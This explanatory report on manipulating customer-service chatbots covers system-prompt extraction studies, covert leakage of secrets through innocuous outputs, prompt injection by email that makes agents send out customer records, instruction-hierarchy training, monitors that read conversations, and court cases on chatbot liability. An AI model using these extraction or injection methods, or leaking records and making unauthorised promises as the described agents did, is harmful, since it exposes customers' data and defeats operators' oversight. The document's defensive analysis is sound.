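Those ten models are all long out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same two-turn test on current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from Serpa and colleagues, who tested nearly every text model available on OpenRouter on 6 October 2026. They put a random 16-character code in each system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent then tried to get the code, and a researcher steered the agent when it faced the most resistant models.

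The agent got the code from 296 of 363 models. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. The remaining 50 did not reveal it, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the last stage, roughly 2,700 further conversations produced only one more success. Some recent models did reveal the code, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also revealed it, although their predecessor GPT-5 did not.

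The agent seldom needed many turns to persuade a model. Including four models released after the October cut-off, it obtained the code 300 times, and at least 272 of those successes took a single message. But most attempts were single messages, so the test shows little about what patient conversation would add. A model counted as leaking if the agent succeeded once, so 296 out of 363 is not a given customer's chance of success. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number.

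Applications that ordinary users build seem no better protected. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT and found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

A model can also give away a secret while refusing to state it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to keep private. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as lists of numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies. At best, it recovered every two-digit secret given to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets given to Opus. It did no better than chance on four-digit secrets given to GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

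The main clue seems to be that models avoid writing a number they have to protect. For a secret of *N* digits, the researchers measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the secret turns up among the *N*-digit numbers that the model writes. If a model protecting the number 47 writes it once in every 1,000 two-digit numbers instead of once in 100, suppression is 0.9. A more emphatic order to protect the number made Claude Opus 4.6 avoid it more and therefore leak more.

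This method would rarely suit an attack on a shop's chatbot. The attacker must know the secret's length and collect thousands of sample replies from the same model beforehand, and open-ended or multi-turn requests revealed almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues also used prompt injection to instruct a personal assistant to encode its owner's social security number in an innocent-looking feature of its text. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model disclosed the number when asked directly.

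### Do service agents recognise a confidential request?

A service agent may also hand over data because nothing marks the request as improper. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models that could query the whole customer database of a simulated company. Customers asked them for other customers' details, internal figures such as how long staff took to handle cases, or confidential rules such as how the company rates sales prospects. When the system prompt did not mention confidentiality, no model refused more than 2.9% of these requests.

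The researchers then added a rule that listed the three kinds of request and required the agent to decline them. The table shows the results in multi-turn conversations, along with the agents' scores on two ordinary customer-facing tasks.

| Model | Refused, no rule | Refused, with rule | Task score, no rule | Task score, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
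| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 28.8% | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 26.7% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 23.8% | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 17.9% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 23.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 28.1% |

Even with an explicit rule, no model refused more than half of the requests. The rule also worked less well in a conversation. Seven of the nine models refused more often when the request came as a single message, and the other two refused equally often either way.

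Huang and colleagues conclude that caution made the agents worse at their ordinary work, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on refusals. The average task score fell from 20.1% to 17.6%, but two models improved, and each score is based on only 200 tasks, so a change of a few points could be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell 11 points in conversation but rose half a point on single messages.

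A judge model checked only whether the agent had clearly declined, so the refusal rates do not measure how often the agents disclosed anything. An agent that searched for a stranger's address and found nothing would count as a failure, as would one that made up an address. The models are also old. The newer agents in *FraudBench* safely handled most attempts to extract customer data, though that test defined success differently.

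### A demonstration with customer records

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how security researchers built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. They got the replica to send them customer records from a test database. The attack used email rather than chat, with the instructions arriving in an email and the agent emailing back the data, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains.

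*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the database held no real customers and that Microsoft later blocked the particular instructions. According to SC Media, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told the conference that rewording the instructions would get around the fix. His company sells security for such agents, but another vendor got a similar result. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes a test in which a Copilot Studio agent disclosed several customers' records. The demonstrations are good evidence that an agent with broad access can give records to a stranger, but they don't measure how often a customer could obtain them through a chat window.

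### Telling a real leak from an invented one

A chatbot asked for its instructions can invent a convincing set, just as it can invent a customer's details, so a screenshot of either is weak evidence of a leak. The operator can settle most cases by comparing the reply with the actual system prompt or with logs of what the tools returned.

Researchers can get the same certainty by planting a marker. Serpa and colleagues used a code of 16 letters and digits, which a model would guess correctly about once in 5 × 10²⁸ attempts, so an exact match proves a leak. But looking for exact matches misses partial and disguised leaks. A similarity score, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, allows small differences in wording but sometimes raises a false alarm. Planting a marker also works for customer data. With the operator's permission, a tester can create an account with distinctive details and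 then ask for them from a different account.

An outsider with neither the prompt nor a marker has to rely on consistency. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 41 commercial models about their instructions in different ways, and accepted an answer if the versions were similar enough in meaning, since inventions should vary more than a real text does. In one case they could compare the result with a prompt that others had recovered from the published software, and the two had nearly the same meaning (a similarity of 0.94). Each attempt should be in a separate chat, because within one chat the model can copy its own earlier invention.

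Consistent answers, however, can still be invented, because a model may have learned in training what a typical system prompt contains and describe the same imaginary one every time. Zheng and colleagues count all 41 models as successful extractions, but about 27% of the models named the wrong company as their developer. A genuine prompt would rarely contain that mistake, so at least some of the recovered text was probably invented. Customers who post the same "leaked" instructions online may likewise have all received the same invented text.

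### A leaked prompt and a leaked record

A leaked system prompt mainly harms the operator. It can embarrass the company, as when Ofonagoro (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*, reported on instructions that Meta had not meant users to read. It can also help someone plan a manipulation. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, attacks worked less often when none of the attacker's models had analyzed the policy, though many companies already publish their refund rules.

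The harm is much greater if the prompt contains a password. Serpa and colleagues point out that the same 16 characters could be meaningless or could open the customer database. They quote OWASP's advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should keep credentials out of it.

A leaked customer record harms someone who had no part in the conversation and may never learn of the leak. The operator can rewrite a prompt or replace a password the same day, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a home address or date of birth. The number of victims can also grow quickly if the chatbot has a tool that returns any customer's record on request, because repeated conversations may expose every record.

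An attacker can also use a leaked record to impersonate the customer. The simulated shop in *τ-bench* identifies customers by email address, or by name and postcode, and a single record could contain all three. With it, the attacker could pass the shop's identity check and ask for a refund or an exchange.

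## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An operator can try to make the model harder to manipulate, or use ordinary software to limit what a manipulated model can do. In tests, better training and well-chosen reminders have made attacks succeed less often, but some still work. A correct authorisation check stops a forbidden refund whatever the customer has said, though it cannot stop the chatbot from promising one. Both approaches also have drawbacks for honest customers.

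### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that attackers could hijack models because the models often gave the same priority to an operator's text and a stranger's text. The paper appeared four months after the Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, and one of its examples is a message ordering a car dealer's chatbot to agree to the same deal.

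The OpenAI researchers generated training examples in which the user's instruction either was compatible with the operator's or conflicted with it. When the instructions were compatible, as they usually would be if the user asked for an answer in Spanish, the model learned to follow both. When they conflicted, the model learned to answer as though it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if no such answer was possible.

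Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, define the ranking exactly. Let C₁ be the set of replies that satisfy OpenAI's own instructions, C₂ those that satisfy the operator's, C₃ the customer's, and C₄ any instructions in text returned by tools. The model should start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and narrow it one step at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

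Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

If a user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model should reply in Spanish, because many Spanish replies also satisfy the operator. If the operator forbids discounts and a user demands 80% off, the model should ignore the demand, because no reply can satisfy both.

The ranking does not help against lies about facts. If the model treats a passenger's false claim to have bought travel insurance as true, the replies in C₂ include a refund.

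The training works fairly well for instructions that do conflict. Wallace and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo and improved its resistance by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of the training. The training did far better than a prompt that only explained the ranking. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its instructions and harmless messages that looked like attacks.

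Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, because a short program can check whether a reply follows them. An attacking model wrote each message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it before it was used in training. Across 16 tests, average resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI also hired 127 people to attack the models and usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of model and type of task, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52.

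In return, the model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these out, resistance to attack rose by another 1.6 points, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, so a developer that measured only resistance would have chosen the version that refuses more honest users.

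The attacks in this training were single messages, but the benefit carried over to multi-turn conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models. When a user's instructions conflicted with the operator's, the model's score rose from 83% to 95%. But those transcripts were fixed, so no attacker could adapt to the new model's replies. Training on complete hostile dialogues might help more, since training on ordinary multi-turn conversations makes models better at them. However, there seems to be no published evidence that training on hostile dialogues makes a service agent keep its refund rules.

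Current models differ widely in how well they rank instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave six models one task in the system prompt and a conflicting one from the user. Before extra training, the models gave exactly the answer the system prompt required in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases, with partly correct answers counted as failures. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tested 32 model configurations, suggests that models follow a rule more reliably when a user openly challenges it than when an ordinary-looking request would break it, and a customer seeking an undeserved refund has good reason to make the request look ordinary.

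### Reminding the model of the policy

An operator that cannot retrain the model can still change its prompt. Nakash and colleagues tried three such changes on the simulated airline. The first put the policy between special tags and told the agent that the policy took priority over everything else, including the customer. The second repeated the whole policy before each reply. The third repeated only the rules relevant to the customer's request.

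The table shows how often the attacker got the agent to take the forbidden action, averaged over the five agents. The top row has ranges because the paper gives two different undefended results for some models.

| Defence | Plain customer, one attempt | CRAFT, one attempt | CRAFT, at least one success in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50–52% | About 68% | 85–88% |
| Ranking stated in the prompt | 50% | 64% | 84% |
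| Whole policy repeated | 42% | 57% | 79% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 34% | 51% | 76% |

Stating the ranking did little, which fits the finding by Wallace and colleagues that training works much better than explanation. Repeating the relevant rules helped most, cutting CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o from 70.0% to 36.2%. But an attacker with four attempts still succeeded on 55% of tasks against GPT-4o, and on 90% against Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Nakash and colleagues write that the average exceeded 80% even with this defence, but their per-model results average 76%.

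The test probably overstates how well the best defence works. The software selected the relevant rules for each task in advance, using a description of what the customer was going to ask for. In live service, it would have to infer the request from the messages of a customer who may be hiding it.

Reminders have also failed in other tests. Resending the whole policy just before the attack made no difference in *TACT-Bench*. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message helped GPT-5 Mini before its extra training, but that after the training most additions of this kind no longer helped, and some did harm. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested a fixed warning about the ranking of instructions against an attacker that adapted its messages. The warning helped Gemma 4 31B, barely affected GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet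 4.6 worse. A reminder costs little, so an operator can reasonably try one, but it should test the reminder on its own model, and again whenever the model changes.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view in interim advice it published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks but adds "do not rely on prompting alone".

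### Moving the rules into software

The shop used by Nakash and colleagues shows the limits of relying on a prompt. The researchers designed its authentication tool to always report a failure, so any change an agent made to an order was a violation. Agents could still change orders because the functions for changing them worked without authentication. If those functions had required successful authentication, no attack would have succeeded against any model, however persuasive the attacker.

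An authorisation check belongs inside the function that performs the action, where the model cannot skip it. At the simulated airline, for example, the function that issues $100 certificates could look up the passenger's membership, insurance and cabin and return an error if none of them qualifies. The model could still call the function for an ineligible passenger, but the call would fail.

Access to records can work the same way. If a customer logs in before the chat, the operator's software can attach her customer number to every tool call and prevent the model from entering a different one. A request for someone else's address then returns nothing. If a customer can't log in, the software can send a code to contact details already on file. Entering that code is stronger proof of identity than knowing an email address or a postcode.

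Discounts are safest if only the pricing system can create them. The chatbot can check with that system whether a customer qualifies for an offer, then pass on any code it returns. The British shop's checkout partly worked this way, but Claudius's shop didn't work this way at all.

A spending cap limits the damage from manipulations that other checks miss. A member of staff has to approve any payment above the cap. Suppose an operator suffers 120 successful manipulations a month. With a cap of £50 per customer, it can lose at most £6,000 to them, provided the attackers cannot easily open new accounts.

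Security agencies recommend much the same design. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, the flaw that Malwarebytes saw in Meta's chatbot, but may never fully fix a language model, because it has no built-in line between instructions and data. He therefore advises operators to limit what the model can do, and not to use one where they cannot accept the remaining risk. The article also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

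Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The operator's software checks permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. An attacker who has taken over a connected scheduling program can therefore use account functions that should have required a new check for each request, and through them reach billing and refunds.

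The six agencies want operators to give agents only the permissions they need and to make them stop and refer uncertain cases to a human. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out a chatbot that resets passwords, and perhaps one that pays refunds. The NCSC's own advice from the same month, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is a little less strict. It tells organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain.

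The joint guidance refers readers elsewhere for more general methods: to Zero Trust Architecture, from the US standards agency NIST, and to OWASP's lists of threats to AI systems. David C notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built with language models.

This advice rests mainly on experience with other kinds of software. No published trial seems to have added such checks to a service agent and counted the attacks that still succeeded. The case for the checks is logical, because if the only function that pays refunds rejects ineligible orders, no conversation can get a refund for one. This holds only if the programmers wrote the check correctly, which they had not done at Instagram.

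### One refund request, step by step

In the earlier example, a customer with a seven-week-old £240 coffee machine falsely claimed that she had reported a fault in the first month. The shop gives refunds only for faults reported within 30 days, but the chatbot accepted her claim and refunded her. Suppose the model accepts her claim again, but the shop has now built the checks described above.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Outcome in her case |
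|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The login system, before the chat starts | Every tool call carries her customer number |
| What does she want? | The model | A refund for a faulty machine |
| Which order is it? | The model proposes one, and the refund function confirms that it is hers | The function finds the order |
| Did she report the fault in time? | The refund function, from dated contact records | It finds no report and returns a refusal |
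| How much, and to which card? | The order and payment records | Not reached (£240, to the card she used) |
| Does a person have to approve it? | A fixed cap, here £100 | Not reached (yes, since £240 is above the cap) |
| What does the chatbot tell her? | The model | An offer of a repair, or a review by staff if she disputes the records |

The model still interprets a rambling complaint, identifies the right order and explains the outcome, which are tasks language models do well. It no longer decides whether the customer told the shop in time, so the payment is the same whether or not the model accepts her claim.

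David C suggests judging the possible damage by assuming the attacker can call the tools directly. In this design, the customer could write the tool calls herself and still not get the £240, because the function would search the same records and find no report.

Checking refund claims against contact records and having staff review them are both easy to get wrong. If the model can add entries to the records and choose their dates, a customer can persuade it to enter a report from six weeks ago and then ask for the refund, so the software has to date each entry itself. If reviewers see only the model's summary, it may present the customer's claim as a fact, so they need to see the records and the customer's own words.

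If she had bought the machine two weeks ago, she could still have reported a fault that did not exist, and no record would have contradicted her. The cap would then have sent the claim to a member of staff, who could not have seen the machine either. The shop could test the returned machine before paying, but honest customers would then have to wait for their money too.

She could also make small claims that stay below the cap, or get the chatbot to write that her refund is on its way. The false message would not trigger a refund, but she could use a screenshot of it to argue with the shop. If she persisted, she could have her case referred to staff again and again, which would take up their time.

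### Watching for manipulation

An operator can also run a monitor, a program that reads conversations and flags suspicious ones. Many companies already filter their chatbots for violence, abuse and other generally harmful content, but these filters catch very few violations of business rules. Varshney and colleagues sent six models requests that a company's policy would forbid, without showing them the policy. Between 9.6% and 19.0% of each model's replies clearly broke the policy, but a content moderation model flagged at most 0.4% of any model's replies as unsafe. Even if every flagged reply had also broken the policy, the moderation model would have caught at most about 3% of the violations.

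A monitor needs access to the operator's rules and often to the earlier turns of the conversation. In some of the bank frauds that Pai and Xian simulated, only the earlier turns showed that a request was dangerous, so a filter that reads one message at a time could not have recognised the danger. Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker still, and David C advises operators to be wary of them because an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways.

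Kariyappa and Suh provide the best evidence for checking the whole conversation. They told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, inserted unrelated turns and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted turn and never with eight. But when they asked the same model only whether the latest message conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right, even after eight turns. A model can evidently detect a conflict when that is its only task, yet still break its instructions when it also has to be helpful.

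They built two monitors from this idea. One reads the conversation while the model is writing its reply, and if it finds a conflict, it discards the reply and adds a warning before the model tries again. The other waits for a draft, reads it and sends it back for rewriting if it breaks a rule. On rules about matters such as capital letters and word counts, the draft-reading monitor cut violations by 81–99% across three models. Against an attacker that adapted its messages, the gains were smaller:

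| Model | Reduction with the monitor that reads the conversation | Reduction with the monitor that reads the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less than either. The conversation monitor had flagged nearly all of the successful attacks, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. This is partly good news for a service agent, because its software could respond to a flag by blocking the tool call or bringing in a human, whether or not the model acts on the warning. The draft monitor missed most of the successful attacks.

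Guo and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the whole conversation along with the reply. With the monitor in place, the paid attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%, a difference of only about a dozen successes in some 265 tasks, which could be due to chance. The researchers also counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor raised an alarm, but a shop would have to deal with false alarms about honest customers.

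False alarms matter a great deal because hostile customers are probably rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations a month are hostile, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor flags 90 hostile conversations and 999 honest ones. If the operator blocks every flagged customer, it turns away about eleven honest customers for each attacker it stops.

Checking each message separately could make this worse. If each message had a 1% chance of a false alarm, each conversation had ten messages, and the errors were independent, about 9,550 honest conversations would set off at least one alarm. These rates are invented. Kariyappa and Suh report a negligible effect on the quality of replies to ordinary requests. No published study seems to compare detection and false-alarm rates in customer service between monitors that read whole conversations and filters that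 read single messages.

Ordinary software can detect some warning signs without a model. An attacker usually needs several tries, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. In a shop with proper checks, each rejected refund or request for someone else's order leaves a log entry. Counting these across all of a customer's chats also catches people who start a new chat after each refusal. One failed call means little, since honest customers mistype order numbers, but thirty in an evening are worth investigating. Turner says the NCSC's interim advice includes keeping transcripts and being able to halt an agent immediately, as DPD did when its chatbot swore.

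### What the defences cost

The two monitors from Kariyappa and Suh increased the median response time by 17% and 48%, even when they found nothing wrong. A reply that takes four seconds without a monitor would take 4.7 seconds with the one that reads the conversation and 5.9 with the one that reads the draft. Most customers would hardly notice the delay in a written chat, but it would be more awkward on the phone. Running a monitor also costs money, because it has to process the conversation again. Checking order dates in a database adds almost no delay.

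Human approval is slower and more expensive. If 2% of 100,000 monthly conversations lead to a refund above the cap and staff spend five minutes on each, approvals take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Customers who write at night may have to wait until morning. A higher cap would save much of this time but allow larger losses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, because a customer could persuade the agent that her request doesn't need it.

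A second model is cheaper than a person, and the six agencies suggest using one to check new tasks against the policy before an agent carries them out. But Anthropic's experience suggests that a second model is a poor substitute for human approval. The AI chief executive that Anthropic placed above Claudius approved most requests for leniency and accepted the same forged documents as genuine.

Fixed rules also take away the discretion that makes good service possible. Suppose the coffee machine's owner really had phoned in the first month, but the employee who answered forgot to record the call. The refund function would reject her claim just as it rejects the liar's. A human could listen to her account, notice that she had bought from the shop for ten years and pay her anyway. The shop can keep some flexibility by letting staff overrule the software, or by giving the chatbot a small goodwill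 budget to use without fixed rules. Attackers will find this budget too, but the shop will know in advance how much it can lose.

Some policies are hard to express in code. Code can compare two dates, but it cannot determine whether a customer's reason for cancelling is serious enough. The operator has to trust the model's judgement, pay a person to decide, or replace the rule with a cruder one, such as accepting only a doctor's certificate. The cruder rule is easier to enforce but excludes some of the people the original was meant to help.

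### Statements that software checks do not stop

An authorisation check runs only when the chatbot tries to call a tool. DPD's chatbot swore and insulted the company without calling one, so no check on refunds or records would have stopped it. The same is true of wrong advice about bereavement fares, an invented case number and an offer to sell a car for a dollar. These checks also don't affect what a model has memorised, which depends on its training data.

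To control what a chatbot says, the operator has to rely largely on the model, which usually follows the operator's rules. When users' requests in *IH-Benchmark* conflicted with a rule against disparaging a brand, 94.7% of replies contained no violation and 1.5% contained a clear one. When the operator had ruled out a topic, the models still answered at least partly in 9.0% of cases. Violations would probably be more common with a customer who kept trying, and a customer needs only one bad reply to take a screenshot.

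Software can show the most important parts of a reply (the price, refund amount and case number) in a separate box filled directly from the company's records, so that the customer can see what the shop has actually agreed to. It can also compare any amount in a draft reply with the pricing system and hold the reply if they differ. This check would catch an offer to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, but not a wrong description of the returns policy, because there is no single number to compare.

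A monitor that reads drafts can look for such sentences, but it also makes mistakes. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the monitor often approved replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to reveal a protected phrase but quoted it in the refusal.

The surest protection is to limit the chatbot to answers that someone has written and approved beforehand. An operator might well do this for questions about law, medicine or prices. Doing it for every question would produce a scripted bot like the one T-Tech replaced, which left more conversations for human staff than its successor does.

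## Who is responsible for what a manipulated chatbot says or does?

Courts in Canada and Germany have held businesses responsible for false statements that their chatbots made in reply to honest questions. No court seems to have decided whether customers can enforce a promise that they manipulated a company's chatbot into making. Those customers would probably lose under ordinary contract law, and a customer who lied to get money might also have committed a crime.

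### The Air Canada decision

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week and wrote to the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

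Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had cost them money. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did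 not produce them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, but the calculation contains two C$10 errors.

The case carries limited legal weight. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains that the tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada offered little evidence and never explained how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have followed a script. Moffatt was also an honest customer who asked a plain question, believed the answer and sent the airline a death certificate. The tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer, but that finding would be hard to apply to someone who had spent an hour steering the chatbot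 towards that answer.

### What courts have decided since

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company run by two doctors. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued because the company's chatbot described both doctors as medical specialists. Neither had specialist qualifications, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The court prohibited the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

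Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its source texts contained no such error. The court replied that the chatbot was a tool under the company's control, so its answers were the company's own conduct. As evidence of that control, it noted that the company had stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding a prompt instruction and a keyword filter. The court also rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, reasoning that many people trust a machine more than a person.

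The judges expressly did not decide whether the result would be different if a user had provoked the false answer with slanted questions. They considered the questions in this case neutral, although one asked directly whether the two men were specialists in plastic surgery. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

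A Chinese court reached a different result in a case described in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). When a user challenged a chatbot's claim about a university campus, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if the claim was wrong, and it was. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI cannot form a legal intention, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer from the developer. The court also gave weight to the developer's warnings about errors. A shop whose chatbot quotes a price for its own goods might not get the same result, because the defendant in this case ran a general AI platform and the promise had nothing to do with anything it sold.

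In December 2024, a federal court in California dismissed a claim over a chatbot's assurances. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) quotes the opinion. The plaintiff, Smith, had repeatedly asked the support chatbot of Substack, a publishing platform, whether the company answered complaints. The chatbot kept telling him that it did, but Substack never answered his. The court found the promise too vague because it did not specify how or when Substack would respond, and Smith had not shown that he had acted on it to his detriment. The court did not rule that a chatbot's promise can never bind a company.

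DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision similar to the Canadian and German ones as of June 2026. The law firm suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The Canadian decision did not apply strict liability, since Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless. He did not explain what precautions would have been enough.

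Legislators and regulators have also begun to rule out the excuse that the AI acted on its own. DLA Piper reports that AB 316, a 2025 California law, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, so a shop could point to a customer's manipulation. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Neither the California law nor the UK guidance settles which of a chatbot's promises a business must keep.

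### Can a chatbot commit its operator to a deal?

Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about a real fare, whereas the Chevrolet and British chatbots agreed to new terms of sale. This difference can change how much a customer who wins a claim receives. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, while a binding contract entitles them to the deal itself or its value in money. The British customer got the deposit back, so damages for misrepresentation would be close to zero, but a binding 80% discount would be worth thousands of pounds.

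One argument that the discount was binding relies on apparent authority. Under this rule, a business can be bound by what it led customers to believe its agent could do, even if it had secretly forbidden the agent to do it. For example, if a shop privately forbids a till assistant to give discounts but she offers a customer 10% off, the shop may have to honour it, because the customer saw that the shop had chosen her to handle sales. The customer's belief must be reasonable and must come from something the business did. An agent's own claims about her authority are not enough.

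Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this rule to chatbots. The company chooses to use a chatbot, gives it the company's branding and an official role, and can test and monitor it. Customers can't see the chatbot's instructions, so they can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. Having to pay for mistakes would also give the company a reason to prevent them.

Hinojosa considers two objections to liability. The first is that it would discourage companies from trying new technology. She answers that companies already bear this risk for junior employees and automated checkouts, and that customers should not have to subsidise innovation. The second is that a disclaimer should be enough. She replies that a standard warning would let companies save money on staff and pass the cost of errors to customers. Her reply is persuasive for a general notice that AI makes mistakes, since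 the company is still inviting customers to use the chatbot. It is less persuasive for a clear notice in the chat window that the chatbot cannot agree prices or discounts, because a customer who has read it could hardly believe otherwise.

A more technical objection is that an agent is normally a person, whereas a chatbot is software. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply the rule without treating AI as a legal person, but English courts have not yet settled how the law should treat a chatbot's statements, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose opinions do not bind courts, concluded that liability for misleading output may arise where a person or company "adopted, authorised or held out" the AI's statements, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

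US law addresses the question more directly. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person and a computer program can form a contract without human review. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that the Act also has rules on errors. A US shop would therefore probably fail if it argued only that no employee had agreed to the sale. It would have to show why this customer should not benefit from it.

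### What changes when the customer steered the chatbot

No court has ruled on the one-dollar car or the 80% discount, so this analysis is based on general rules. The two most important rules both depend on what the customer knew.

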